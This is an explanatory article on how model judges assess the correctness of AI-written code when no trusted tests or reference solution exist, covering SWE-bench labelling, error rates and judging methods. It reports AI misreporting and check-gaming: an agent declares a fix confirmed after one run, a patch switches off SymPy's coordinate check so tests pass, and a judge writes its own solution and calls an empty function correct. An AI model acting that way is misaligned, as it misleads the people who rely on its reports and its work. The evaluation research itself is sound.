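# Judging whether AI-written code is correct when there is no answer key

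## Coding agents, tests and model judges

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits its files, runs commands and returns a finished change. A model judge is a language model that reads code and decides whether it meets its specification, a statement of what the code should do, usually in ordinary language. Programmers have traditionally checked this by running the code on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. Model judges are of most interest when there is no such answer key, meaning no trusted tests and no reference solution (an implementation already accepted as correct).

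AI-written code now commonly has to be judged without an answer key. Agents write much of the new code, and its volume quickly outgrows what people can check thoroughly, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Tests that cover enough of a program's behaviour to show whether it is correct are often missing. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for building a judge that doesn't need tests.

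### From issue to patch

Pylint inspects Python source code and prints warnings. It can warn about comments that begin with a tag such as TODO, and its `--notes` option lets the user choose the tags. One user chose `YES` and `???`, then ran pylint on a file with one comment of each kind. Pylint warned about the `YES` comment but not the `???` comment. The user reported the bug in an issue on the project's public page and included the command, the output and the expected output.

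In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave this issue to their agent. It was an early system, but later agents work in much the same loop. The model writes a short thought and a command, then the computer runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads before its next step.

The agent first wrote a small file with the two comments from the report and ran pylint on it, which reproduced the fault. It then searched the code for `--notes`, but two attempts failed because the search program treated `--notes` as one of its own options. A search for plain `notes` found 24 matches, including nine in `misc.py`, where the agent found the lines that build the search pattern for tags. The pattern ended in `\b`, which matches a word boundary, a point with a letter, digit or underscore on one side and none on the other. There is no such point between the last question mark of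 `???` and the colon after it, so the pattern could not match. The agent replaced `\b` with an ending that accepts either the end of the text or any next character except a letter, digit or underscore.

A patch is a proposed change to an existing codebase, shown as lines added and removed. This one altered two lines in the same way. Here is the second, with the old version above the new:

```
- regex_string = rf"#\s*({notes})\b"
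+ regex_string = rf"#\s*({notes})(?=\W|$)"
```

After the edit, the agent ran pylint on its two comments again, got both warnings, deleted the small file and submitted the patch. It wrote that the new output "means the fix has resolved the issue", but its only evidence was a single run on the example from the bug report.

Some newer agents also grade themselves. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent ends a task by submitting a brief summary, a list of files and its own rating of the outcome as success, partial success or failure. Only the files count towards the benchmark result.

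### How tests label a patch

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django could give uploaded files different access permissions depending on whether the upload was held in memory or in a temporary file. The test saves one file of each kind and checks that both end up with permission code 644, which lets everybody read the file but only the owner change it. The test failed on the unpatched code because the temporary file had code 600, which gives access only to the owner, and passed on the patched code.

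Such a test is evidence for a fix because it fails before the patch and passes after it. A test that passes both times doesn't show whether the patch fixed the fault, though it is still useful for checking whether the patch broke something that used to work.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, on this idea. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the human-written change, and kept only the cases in which at least one test failed without it and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the average human fix touches about 33 lines.

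For each task, an agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The tests that came with the fix are hidden tests, which researchers use to label code as correct or defective and which neither the code's author nor the judge sees. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) sorts them into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch. Pass-to-pass tests must pass both before and after the patch, to check that fixing one fault does not cause another. A patch counts as a success if it applies cleanly to the codebase and passes every test in both groups, and as defective if any test fails. When Guo and colleagues label patches this way, they remove any changes the agent made to the test files before running the official tests.

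Software engineers created SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task variant of SWE-bench, by manually removing issues that were too vague and tests that were too strict, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes other variants that extend the benchmark to Java and other languages, or to issues that include images.

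The pylint patch is labelled "correct" because it passes the tests for its issue, but it does not behave exactly like the official fix. The official fix requires a colon, a space or the end of the text after a tag, while the agent's pattern also accepts other punctuation. A comment that starts with `# TODO(alice)` therefore triggers a warning under the agent's patch but not under the official one. Yang and colleagues noticed the difference and cautioned that the agent's version might have side effects that the existing tests do not capture. The label means only that a patch passed a particular set of tests, which does not settle how far to trust it.

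### What a judge receives and returns

In *From Code to Courtroom*, a survey of model judges in software engineering, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) define a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs. With words in place of their symbols, it looks like this:

judge(type, criteria, item, reference) → (result, explanation, feedback)

The item is the code. The criteria can include readability or helpfulness, but correctness is the one that matters here. The reference is optional. The formula has no separate place for the specification, which in practice accompanies the item, as the issue text would accompany the pylint patch. The type specifies whether the model judges one candidate alone, compares two, or ranks a longer list. Comparison is good for picking the better of two patches, but both may be defective, so deciding whether code is correct means judging each candidate by itself.

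The simplest output from a reviewer, a judge that checks patches to a codebase, is a verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ask their reviewer for a pass or fail verdict, feedback and a list of findings. They instruct it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Complaints about style, security, speed or complexity go into the feedback and do not affect the verdict. Guo and colleagues allow a third answer, "uncertain", and require a reason and supporting evidence.

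Other judges return a score. Shum and colleagues trained a model to answer YES or NO to the question whether an agent resolved its issue. They then read off the probability that the model gives to each word and compute

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A score between 0 and 1 is useful for ranking many attempts at one task, but someone has to choose a threshold to turn it into a decision.

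Commercial reviewers tend to combine these forms with written comments. In a published example of instructions, OpenAI (2025) tells its Codex agent to list each problem with the affected file and lines, then give an overall verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", a brief justification and a confidence score from 0 to 1. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, a developer can request a review by mentioning Codex in a comment on a pull request. Codex posts its review there and, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, flags only problems in the two highest priority classes.

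### Reference-free and execution-free judges

A reference-free judge has neither a reference solution nor trusted tests, while an execution-free judge does not run the code. He and colleagues list the two properties separately in an earlier version of their survey, and judges exist with either, both or neither.

A model judge can use the official tests without running them. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show a model the patch and one official test at a time, and ask it to predict whether the test would pass. If the model predicts any failure, the whole patch counts as a failure. They avoid running the tests because that requires a working copy of the project's whole software environment, which takes a lot of labour to set up and may be impossible across the range of codebases in industry.

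| | Nobody on the judge's side runs the code (execution-free) | The judge, or the system that feeds it, runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| **No reference solution and no trusted tests (reference-free)** | Shum and colleagues: a model reads the full record of the agent's work and returns a score | Shen and colleagues: a reviewer gets the issue, the codebase and the patch, and may write and run tests of its own |
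| **Reference solution or trusted tests available** | Yadavally and colleagues: a model reads the official tests and predicts their results | Guo and colleagues, in one of their experiments: a reviewer reads the actual results of the official tests |

The execution-free judge in the upper left cell may well read about code running, since the record of an agent's work can include output from tests the agent ran. "Execution-free" means only that no code is run on the judge's side. The lower right cell is mostly a research tool. Guo and colleagues use it to find out how well a reviewer could do with decisive evidence, and they do not propose it for everyday use, where official tests for a new patch do not exist.

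Only the upper row matters when there is no answer key. In that row, the difference between the columns is large in practice. The reviewer in the right-hand cell could have run the pylint patch on `# TODO(alice)` and seen the result, while the judge in the left-hand cell would have had to work out the result from the pattern.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can accept an incorrect program or reject a correct one. Suppose hidden tests have labelled ten programs correct or incorrect, and a judge gives a verdict on each without seeing the tests or the labels.

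| Program | Hidden tests | Judge's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | accept | right |
| 2 | pass | accept | right |
| 3 | pass | reject | false rejection |
| 4 | fail | reject | right |
| 5 | pass | accept | right |
| 6 | pass | accept | right |
| 7 | fail | accept | false acceptance |
| 8 | pass | reject | false rejection |
| 9 | pass | accept | right |
| 10 | pass | accept | right |

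The false acceptance rate is the share of defective programs that the judge accepts, in this example 1 out of 2, or 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the judge rejects, here 2 out of 8, or 25%. Shen and colleagues call these rates "false success" and "false alarm", while Guo and colleagues call them "miss rate" and "over-rejection".

Plain accuracy can favor a judge that misses every defect. The judge in the table agrees with the tests on seven programs out of ten. A judge that accepted every program would agree on eight, but its false acceptance rate would be 100%. For this reason, Shen and colleagues also report the average of the share of defective programs rejected and the share of correct programs accepted. By that measure, the judge in the table gets 62.5% and the one that accepts everything gets 50%.

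When a judge returns scores, a stricter threshold never raises the false acceptance rate or lowers the false rejection rate, so reducing one error can increase the other. A judge that can answer "uncertain" can also lower its false acceptance rate without catching more defects. If the judge had abstained on program 7, its false acceptance rate would have fallen to zero, but it would still have caught only one of the two defects. Guo and colleagues therefore separately report the share of defective patches that the reviewer rejects, counting abstentions in the denominator.

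The share of accepted programs that are defective depends on the mix of programs the judge is given, as well as on its two error rates. In the table, the judge accepted seven programs, of which one (about 14%) was defective. If the same judge were given 100 correct programs and 100 defective ones, with the same error rates, it would accept 75 of the correct programs and 50 of the defective ones, so 40% of the programs it accepted would be defective.

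## What counts as correct when there is no answer key

False acceptance and false rejection rates measure how often a judge's verdicts disagree with the results of hidden tests. The comparison is fair only if the tests are correct, and for many programs the right answer is not obvious.

### Correctness as a relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* treats correctness as a relation between a program and its specification. For example, a function that returns 0 for an empty list is right under one specification and wrong under another. The entry quotes Raymond Turner, who wrote that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over a program, which means that if the two don't match, the program has to change.

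One can write a specification as a set S of acceptable pairs of input and output. A program p is then correct if

(x, p(x)) ∈ S for every input x that the specification covers.

S may contain several acceptable outputs for the same input, so two correct programs need not behave identically.

A program can also meet its specification and still disappoint the people who asked for it. The encyclopedia's example is a phone app that filters out calls from call centres. The specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days and block any number on it. An app that did all this perfectly would still let through calls from a call centre that had changed its number since the last update. A judge that compares code with the specification should accept the app, because the fault lies in the specification. Turner accepts that people revise specifications that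 turn out not to capture what the client wanted.

### The oracle problem

Even with a settled specification, someone has to work out whether a particular output is right. Software testers call any procedure that decides this an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling desired behaviour from faulty behaviour for a given input. By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades on programs that generate test inputs automatically, but such inputs are of limited use if nobody knows what the outputs should be.

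Barr and colleagues sort the available oracles by where they come from. Some rest on a formal specification, while others derive from documentation, an earlier version of the program or a similar source. Crashes can be judged without a specification because they are almost always faults. When none of these is enough, a person has to look at the output. Even then, the person may not be able to tell whether it is correct, because some programs were, in a phrase the survey quotes, "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

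The survey also defines ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. For judges of whole programs, soundness would mean a false acceptance rate of zero, and completeness a false rejection rate of zero. Barr and colleagues add that nobody has access to the ground truth except in trivial cases.

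An oracle for single outputs would still not settle whether a whole program is correct, because most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, also implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves as specified.

No checker can always tell whether a program squares its input. To see why, suppose one could. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program that first runs A on i and then returns the square of its own input. If A eventually stops, the new program squares its input correctly. If A never stops, the new program never returns anything. The checker's result for the new program would reveal whether A stops on i. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

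The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but people can still prove particular programs correct, and a checker can be useful even if it sometimes errs or gives no answer. A reference solution doesn't remove the limit, since no procedure can always decide whether two programs agree on every input. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a weaker notion of correctness, based on how likely a generated program is to give a wrong output on an input drawn at random from a distribution meant to represent expected use. Anyone with a reference solution can estimate this probability by running both programs on many such inputs. The estimate is a poor guide to how the program handles rare inputs, where many bugs occur.

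### What may be missing

"No answer key" can mean any of four things, and a correct answer exists in only some of those cases.

If there is no reference solution, the judge can't compare the code with an accepted program, but the specification may still determine every output. For example, anyone can check that a list is in order without a second sorting program. If there are no trusted tests, someone can write them by working out the expected outputs from the specification. If there is nowhere to run the code, perhaps because it needs a private database or a library version that is hard to install, the judge has to predict its behaviour by reading it. In each case the code either meets its specification or does not, but it can be hard to find out which.

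An unsettled specification is a different problem. If nobody has decided what the program should do on some input, its output for that input may be neither right nor wrong.

Correctness is easier to judge when an agent translates a working program into another language, because the old program's output can serve as the answer key. One can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Testers already do this when they check that a new version of a program has not broken old features. Barr and colleagues point out that these testers assume the previous version is a good oracle for whatever was not supposed to change.

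The old program can only partly serve as the oracle for a bug fix, because it is wrong somewhere and someone has to decide where. In the pylint case, the old program and the agent's patch both warn about comments such as `# TODO(alice)`, but the official fix doesn't. Whether the agent's patch or the official fix is wrong depends on whether we judge by the old program or by the official fix, and the text of the issue doesn't settle which to use.

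### Removing duplicates from a list

Suppose that the whole specification is "remove duplicates from a list". Here are two programs in Python:

```
def a(xs): return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))
def b(xs): return sorted(set(xs))
```

Given [3, 1, 3, 2], program `a` keeps the first appearance of each number and returns [3, 1, 2], while program `b` returns [1, 2, 3]. Both outputs contain each number exactly once, but nothing in the specification indicates whether the order matters.

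| What the user meant | Program `a` | Program `b` |
|---|---|---|
| Any order will do | correct | correct |
| Keep the order of first appearance | correct | defective |
| Return the numbers in ascending order | defective | correct |

Running the programs confirms that they differ, but no number of runs will show which output the user wanted. A stronger judge couldn't tell either if it had only that sentence to go on.

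A judge that can read the surrounding code can often settle what an ambiguous specification leaves open. If a list holds search results with the best match first, sorting it alphabetically would destroy the ranking. If the next step only counts the items, it doesn't matter whether the program sorts them. When the context doesn't help, the judge can ask which reading was intended, or accept the program and state which reading it assumed, since a plain "correct" would hide the guess.

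Even a vague specification rules out some programs. A program that returned [3, 1, 3, 2] unchanged, or dropped the 2, would be wrong on every row of the table, so a judge can reject it without knowing what order the user wanted.

A common way to look for errors without an answer key is to compare several programs written for the same task. Valentin and colleagues start from the premise that if two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is incorrect. This follows from their set-up, in which every task has a single correct function, but it fails in the top row of the table, where two different functions are both correct. Programs may disagree because one has a bug, or because nobody has settled what the program should do.

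### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Tests are only a stand-in for correctness. They try a finite number of inputs, so they can reveal faults but can't show that there are none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970. Researchers working on automatic bug repair encountered this problem well before coding agents existed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite a 2015 check of 84 machine-generated patches that had passed their tests, of which only 11 were correct. They also mention the project now known as EvalPlus, in which Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programs, by using a language model and automatically changing existing inputs.

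Wang and colleagues then audited SWE-bench Verified, the hand-filtered version of SWE-bench. Three agent systems had produced 877 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the official fix changed, so they first ran all of each project's test files. They found 68 defective patches (7.8%), excluding failures that concerned only coding conventions.

PatchDiff looks for differences between an agent's patch and the official fix that no existing test covers. It traces which functions a patch affects, then gives a language model both versions and asks for a test that passes under one and fails under the other. It runs each test 20 times under each version to weed out tests that fail at random. PatchDiff found a genuine difference for 29.6% of the 877 patches.

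A patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in question.

One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that, in a particular mode, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The agent's patch switched off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The error went away and the tests passed, but the library would now accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary. The official fix repaired the check instead.

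The correctness of one patch was left undecided. It was for a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, that stopped users from saving certain figures to a file. Both the agent's patch and the official fix made saving work, but they differed in whether a figure loaded from the file still had access to its canvas, the object it is drawn on, and nobody had said whether it should.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of all test-passing patches are incorrect, which inflates the agents' reported success rates by about six percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as incorrect, the same arithmetic gives about 31%. Most of the uncertainty about how many of these patches are correct therefore comes from the specifications, and better tests would not reduce it.

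Suppose that 11 of every 100 patches that pass the benchmark's tests are defective. A perfect judge would reject those 11, but an evaluation against the benchmark's labels would record a false rejection rate of 11%.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *UTBoost* using a different method. They had a language model write extra tests for each task, ran the official fix and the agents' patches on them, and had two of the researchers review the cases where the results differed. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, another chart library, handle missing data. The official test used only data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two columns no longer had the same length. It passed the official test but failed when only x had a missing value.

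Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak, and they added new tests. Of the 584 agent-submitted patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new ones. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since it covers only tasks known to have weak tests. The researchers also found faults in the program that reads the test results. With the program repaired and the new tests included, they counted 169 wrongly passed patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite.

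Stricter tests also introduce errors. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) started with 90 patches for Django that had all passed the official tests. A stricter set of tests labelled 60 of them wrong and 30 correct. Language-model agents then rechecked every label using written rules, and the researchers checked the results. Eight patches labelled wrong turned out to be correct. For seven of those, the stricter test had required a detail of the official fix that the issue never mentioned, such as the wording of a message or the name of a helper function. Three patches labelled correct turned out to be wrong. For each, the researchers could name an input that the official fix handled but the patch did not, and that no test had covered. In total, 11 of the 90 labels were wrong, even though every patch had given the same test results in three separate runs.

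### Asking the maintainers

Another option is to ask a project's maintainers, who decide what code goes into it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR did not tell them which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

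The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged every one of them years earlier. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the automatic tests.

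The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons concern correctness in the sense used here, so the share of patches rejected is not a rate of incorrect code. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, which METR could not keep running on such old versions of the code. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments.

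The study gives some reassurance about the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid patch. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this error in only one issue.

### When human ratings are the answer key

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted, which suggests that their judgments were partly a matter of taste. Judgments of qualities such as readability may be mostly taste. Researchers who test model judges on these qualities usually collect ratings from several people and treat the median or mean as the right answer. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) call this the "ground-truth illusion" in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. If three people rate a piece of code 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, the median is 3, the same as if all three had rated it 3.

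A reanalysis examined three sets of ratings that earlier studies had used to test model judges. In one, six people had rated how well 400 commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to their changes) explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages, and for half of them the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. In another, nine computer science students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. Their agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

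Pooling such ratings can make a judge look better than people. On the half of the commit messages that raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But a median is easier to agree with than another person's rating because it smooths out individual quirks. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Over all the messages, GPT-4 scored slightly below the human raters. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the judges from the original studies.

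The study did not test how well models judge functional correctness. Disagreements about correctness also call for different treatment from disagreements about readability. Three people who give the same code different marks for readability may each be accurately reporting how easy they found it to read. But if three reviewers disagree about whether a patch meets a settled specification, at least one is wrong, and a single input may be enough to show who.

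## How a model judges a program by reading it

A judge that cannot run the code and has no answer key must work from the specification and the program alone. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, give a small example of the faults it has to catch. The specification asks for a function that puts the letters of each word in alphabetical order but leaves the words and spaces in place, so that "hello world" becomes "ehllo dlorw". This version is faulty:

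```
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return ' '.join([sorted(list(i)) for i in s.split(' ')])
```

The function splits the sentence at the spaces and sorts the letters of each word. In Python, `sorted` returns a list of letters, and the function never turns that list back into a word. The outer `join` can only combine strings, so the function stops with an error on every sentence. A correct version wraps the sorted letters in `''.join(...)` and is otherwise identical.

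### Asking for a verdict or a score

The most direct method is to show a model the specification and the code with the instruction "Determine the correctness of the code snippet. Output Yes or No." The model answers with one word in a single call and writes nothing down first, so it has to spot the missing `''.join` as it reads. When Tong and Zhang tried this with GPT-3.5, its verdicts agreed with the test results for 65% of programs on HumanEval-X, a set of introductory tasks in five programming languages, and for 40% on competition problems from the APPS set.

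A judge can also give a mark, which is meant to distinguish nearly correct code from code that is badly wrong. ICE-Score, an earlier method, asked for a mark from 0 to 4. It gave a 2 to both the faulty `anti_shuffle` and a version with an empty body. Two correct versions got 3.5 and 3. Tong and Zhang accepted only a 4 when they turned such marks into verdicts, so both correct versions would fail under their rule.

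Models have trouble using a rating scale consistently. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores for free-text answers vary between runs, cluster near the top of the scale and often tie. For code, *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that scores were too low on average, and that judges were better at ranking programs than at scoring them accurately. Judges that worked as agents ranked programs better than other judges, but their scores were less accurate.

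One remedy that needs no extra calls is to average all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the single mark it happens to write. If the model assigns 3 and 4 a probability of one half each, the score is 3.5 every time. Shum and colleagues use the same principle to compute a score from the probabilities of YES and NO.

### Comparing candidates

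When an agent has written several versions of a program, a judge can compare them with each other instead of scoring each on a fixed scale. With the faulty `anti_shuffle` next to the correct one, the judge only has to work out what the extra `''.join` is for. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each task and then chose one. Always taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the tasks. Choosing by individual scores raised this to 28.3%, and choosing by pairwise comparison raised it to 33.3%.

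Comparing every pair among n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or 120 for 16 candidates. Singh and colleagues used only 48 calls for the same number of candidates on a set of programming problems, because their method mostly pairs candidates with similar scores. Judges can also favour a program because it is shown first or second. A careful comparison therefore shows each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, uses individual scores to avoid this problem.

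Scoring candidates in larger groups can take less compute. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, put candidates into random groups of four and had the model score each group in one call. With 128 candidates, a round takes 32 calls instead of 128, though each call is longer. On programming problems, the method's best accuracy was about the same as that of scoring candidates individually or in pairs, and one of the two models reached that level with 18% less compute. Groups of eight increased the judge's systematic errors on code.

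### Writing an analysis before the verdict

Tong and Zhang designed CodeJudge to make a model analyze code before judging it. It calls the model twice. In the first call, the model lists what the specification requires, works through the code and reports any requirement the code does not meet. In the second, it reads only this report and answers Yes or No to whether the code is correct. For `anti_shuffle`, the report stated that the code "does not join the sorted letters back into words", and the answer was No. The verdict was right, but the report also stated that the function returns lists of letters, when it actually crashes.

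With GPT-3.5 and no reference solution, the extra call raised agreement with the tests from 65% to 73% on HumanEval-X and from 40% to 57% on APPS. A judgment took just under three seconds.

The first prompt also tells the model not to write a corrected version. Tong and Zhang saw why this matters when they tried the then-popular instruction to think step by step. When given an empty function to review, the model wrote a complete solution of its own and concluded that "this code snippet" met the requirements. In another case, the model first declared a correct function incomplete, then supported this by falsely claiming that the function ignored how often each number appeared.

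A second version of CodeJudge estimates how far a program is from correct. The model looks for eight types of problem, and each type has a fixed penalty.

| Severity | Types of problem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | A different method from the expected one; missing import; no handling of unexpected events; inefficient code | 0 |
| Small | Edge case not handled | 5 |
| Major | Logic error | 50 |
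| Fatal | Undefined function or variable; unfinished code | 100 |

With s small, m major and f fatal problems, the score is

score = 1 − min(100, 5s + 50m + 100f) / 100.

The model found one major problem in `anti_shuffle`, so the function scored 0.5. That is high for a function that never returns anything, but the score is meant to reflect how useful the code is to a programmer, who could fix this function with one small edit. It is less suitable for deciding whether code is correct. For example, a missing import does not lower the score, but it can crash a program as surely as an undefined function can.

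Tong and Zhang examined 600 of CodeJudge's wrong verdicts. In 53% the model had misread the code's logic, and in 26% it had misread the task. In the other 21% it had faulted the code for lacking error handling that the task did not require, such as a check for invalid input.

### Searching over lines of reasoning

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-Judge*, break the verdict into small checks and search for a good sequence of them. Each check looks at the code from one angle, such as whether its logic covers the required functions, and ends in a yes or no. The search has eight rounds, each of which works like this:

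1. The search follows the most promising sequence of checks found so far.
2. It adds a check that this sequence has not used, and the model carries it out.
3. It keeps adding checks until the sequence reaches its maximum length of nine steps. A majority vote of the answers, combined with one overall evaluation, gives the verdict for that sequence.
4. If the verdict agrees with the result of some simulated tests, every check in the sequence earns credit.

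"Most promising" mainly means the highest value of

Q/N + 3 × √(ln N_parent / N),

where Q is the credit a check has earned at that point in the tree, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent is the number of visits to the step before. The first term favours checks that have earned credit, and the second favours checks that the search has rarely tried. At the end, the method picks one sequence at random, with better odds for those with more credit, and returns its verdict.

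In the simulated tests, the judge predicts the program's output instead of running the code. Before the search, GPT-4o writes test cases from the specification and rechecks each one five times, and the method discards any that do not pass consistently. The judge then takes three of the test inputs and, acting as a Python interpreter, traces the program line by line to work out the output, seven times for each input. The majority decides each test, and the program must pass all three. A judge that traced "hello world" through `anti_shuffle` would reach the outer `join` with two lists instead of two words. This error is harder to overlook when the judge has to write down the value of every variable.

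The search is meant to stop the judge from relying on a general impression or overlooking a requirement. In the best-known result, where the prompts included a reference solution, the search raised the accuracy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, from 41% to 80% on 100 APPS problems. Without a reference solution, the same model's accuracy rose from 49% to 71%.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to check whether two words have the same characters. The code sorts both words and compares the results, so it also requires each letter to appear equally often, which the hidden tests do not. The model accepted the code when prompted directly. The search rejected it by five checks to three, and the three checks in favour approved the code even though their analysis described the mismatch.

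Reasoning models have since made much of this machinery unnecessary. They write out their reasoning at length before they answer, without a special prompt. In the same experiments, again without reference solutions, the early reasoning model o1-mini scored 89% on HumanEval-X and 78% on APPS. MCTS-Judge's best scores with any of its five models were 85% and 74%, though it beat o1-mini by 74% to 71% on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries. CodeJudge's separate analysis step is now mostly obsolete for the same reason.

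### Describing the code first

A judge that knows what a program is supposed to do may misread what it does. *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoA, a method in which one model call describes the code's behaviour in ordinary language. A second call then compares that description with the task, without access to the code.

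This is mainly meant to prevent false rejections. One test program returns the sum and product of a list. For an empty list it should return 0 and 1, and it does, because it starts from those values. CodeJudge's prompts led the model to claim that the product would be 0, since the code had no special check for empty lists. The description was correct on this point, and the second call accepted the program.

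A judge that reads only a description of a program can miss a fault that the description leaves out. "Splits the sentence into words, sorts the letters of each word and joins the words with spaces" is a fair summary of what `anti_shuffle` tries to do, and a judge that read only this would accept the faulty function. Patel and colleagues found that CoCoA often missed small bugs, such as `<` in place of `<=`, for this reason. With more detailed descriptions, it caught more of these bugs but again rejected correct programs.

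They report accuracy and F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that the judge accepts. Half of their test programs were correct, so it is possible to work out the two error rates. These are for GPT-4o-mini, with CoCoA at whichever of five levels of detail gave the best F1:

| Method | HumanEval-X, Python: false acceptance | HumanEval-X, Python: false rejection | APPS: false acceptance | APPS: false rejection |
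|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge | 3% | 86% | 4% | 89% |
| MCTS-Judge | 11% | 66% | 36% | 63% |
| CoCoA | 33% | 24% | 95% | 2% |

On the easier Python tasks, CoCoA is much better balanced between accepting and rejecting programs. On APPS it accepted nearly every program. Its F1 there was 66.7%, the score a judge would get by accepting them all, and its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. The high F1 scores on hard problems are therefore weak evidence that the method can find bugs.

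CoCoA needs only two model calls per program, whereas MCTS-Judge needs so many successive calls that Patel and colleagues tested it with only one model and on only some of their datasets.

### Panels and repeated judgments

Another approach is to put the same program to several judges and combine their scores. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, built a panel called SWE-Judge, in which one model judges the code using five strategies:

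- score the code directly
- recheck the reasons for that score and adjust it
- compare the code's behaviour with that of a reference solution
- write tests, then predict whether the code would pass them
- list the key properties of the reference solution and look for them in the code

The direct strategy has two versions, one with a reference solution and one without, which brings the total to six strategies and allows 57 combinations of two or more. SWE-Judge tries every combination on ten programs that people have already scored, keeps the one that agrees best with their scores, and from then on averages the scores from the strategies in it. Each strategy takes one or two model calls. Most use a reference solution, even to write the tests, so only direct scoring and rechecking would work as described without an answer key.

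A panel is meant to cancel out the quirks of any one prompt. On 189 bug-fixing patches, the correlation with human scores was 0.35 for a simple prompt, 0.61 for the average of all six panel members, and 0.78 for a team chosen from the panel. However, ten examples are few for choosing among 57 possible teams, and the chosen team did no better than the full panel on one of the four datasets.

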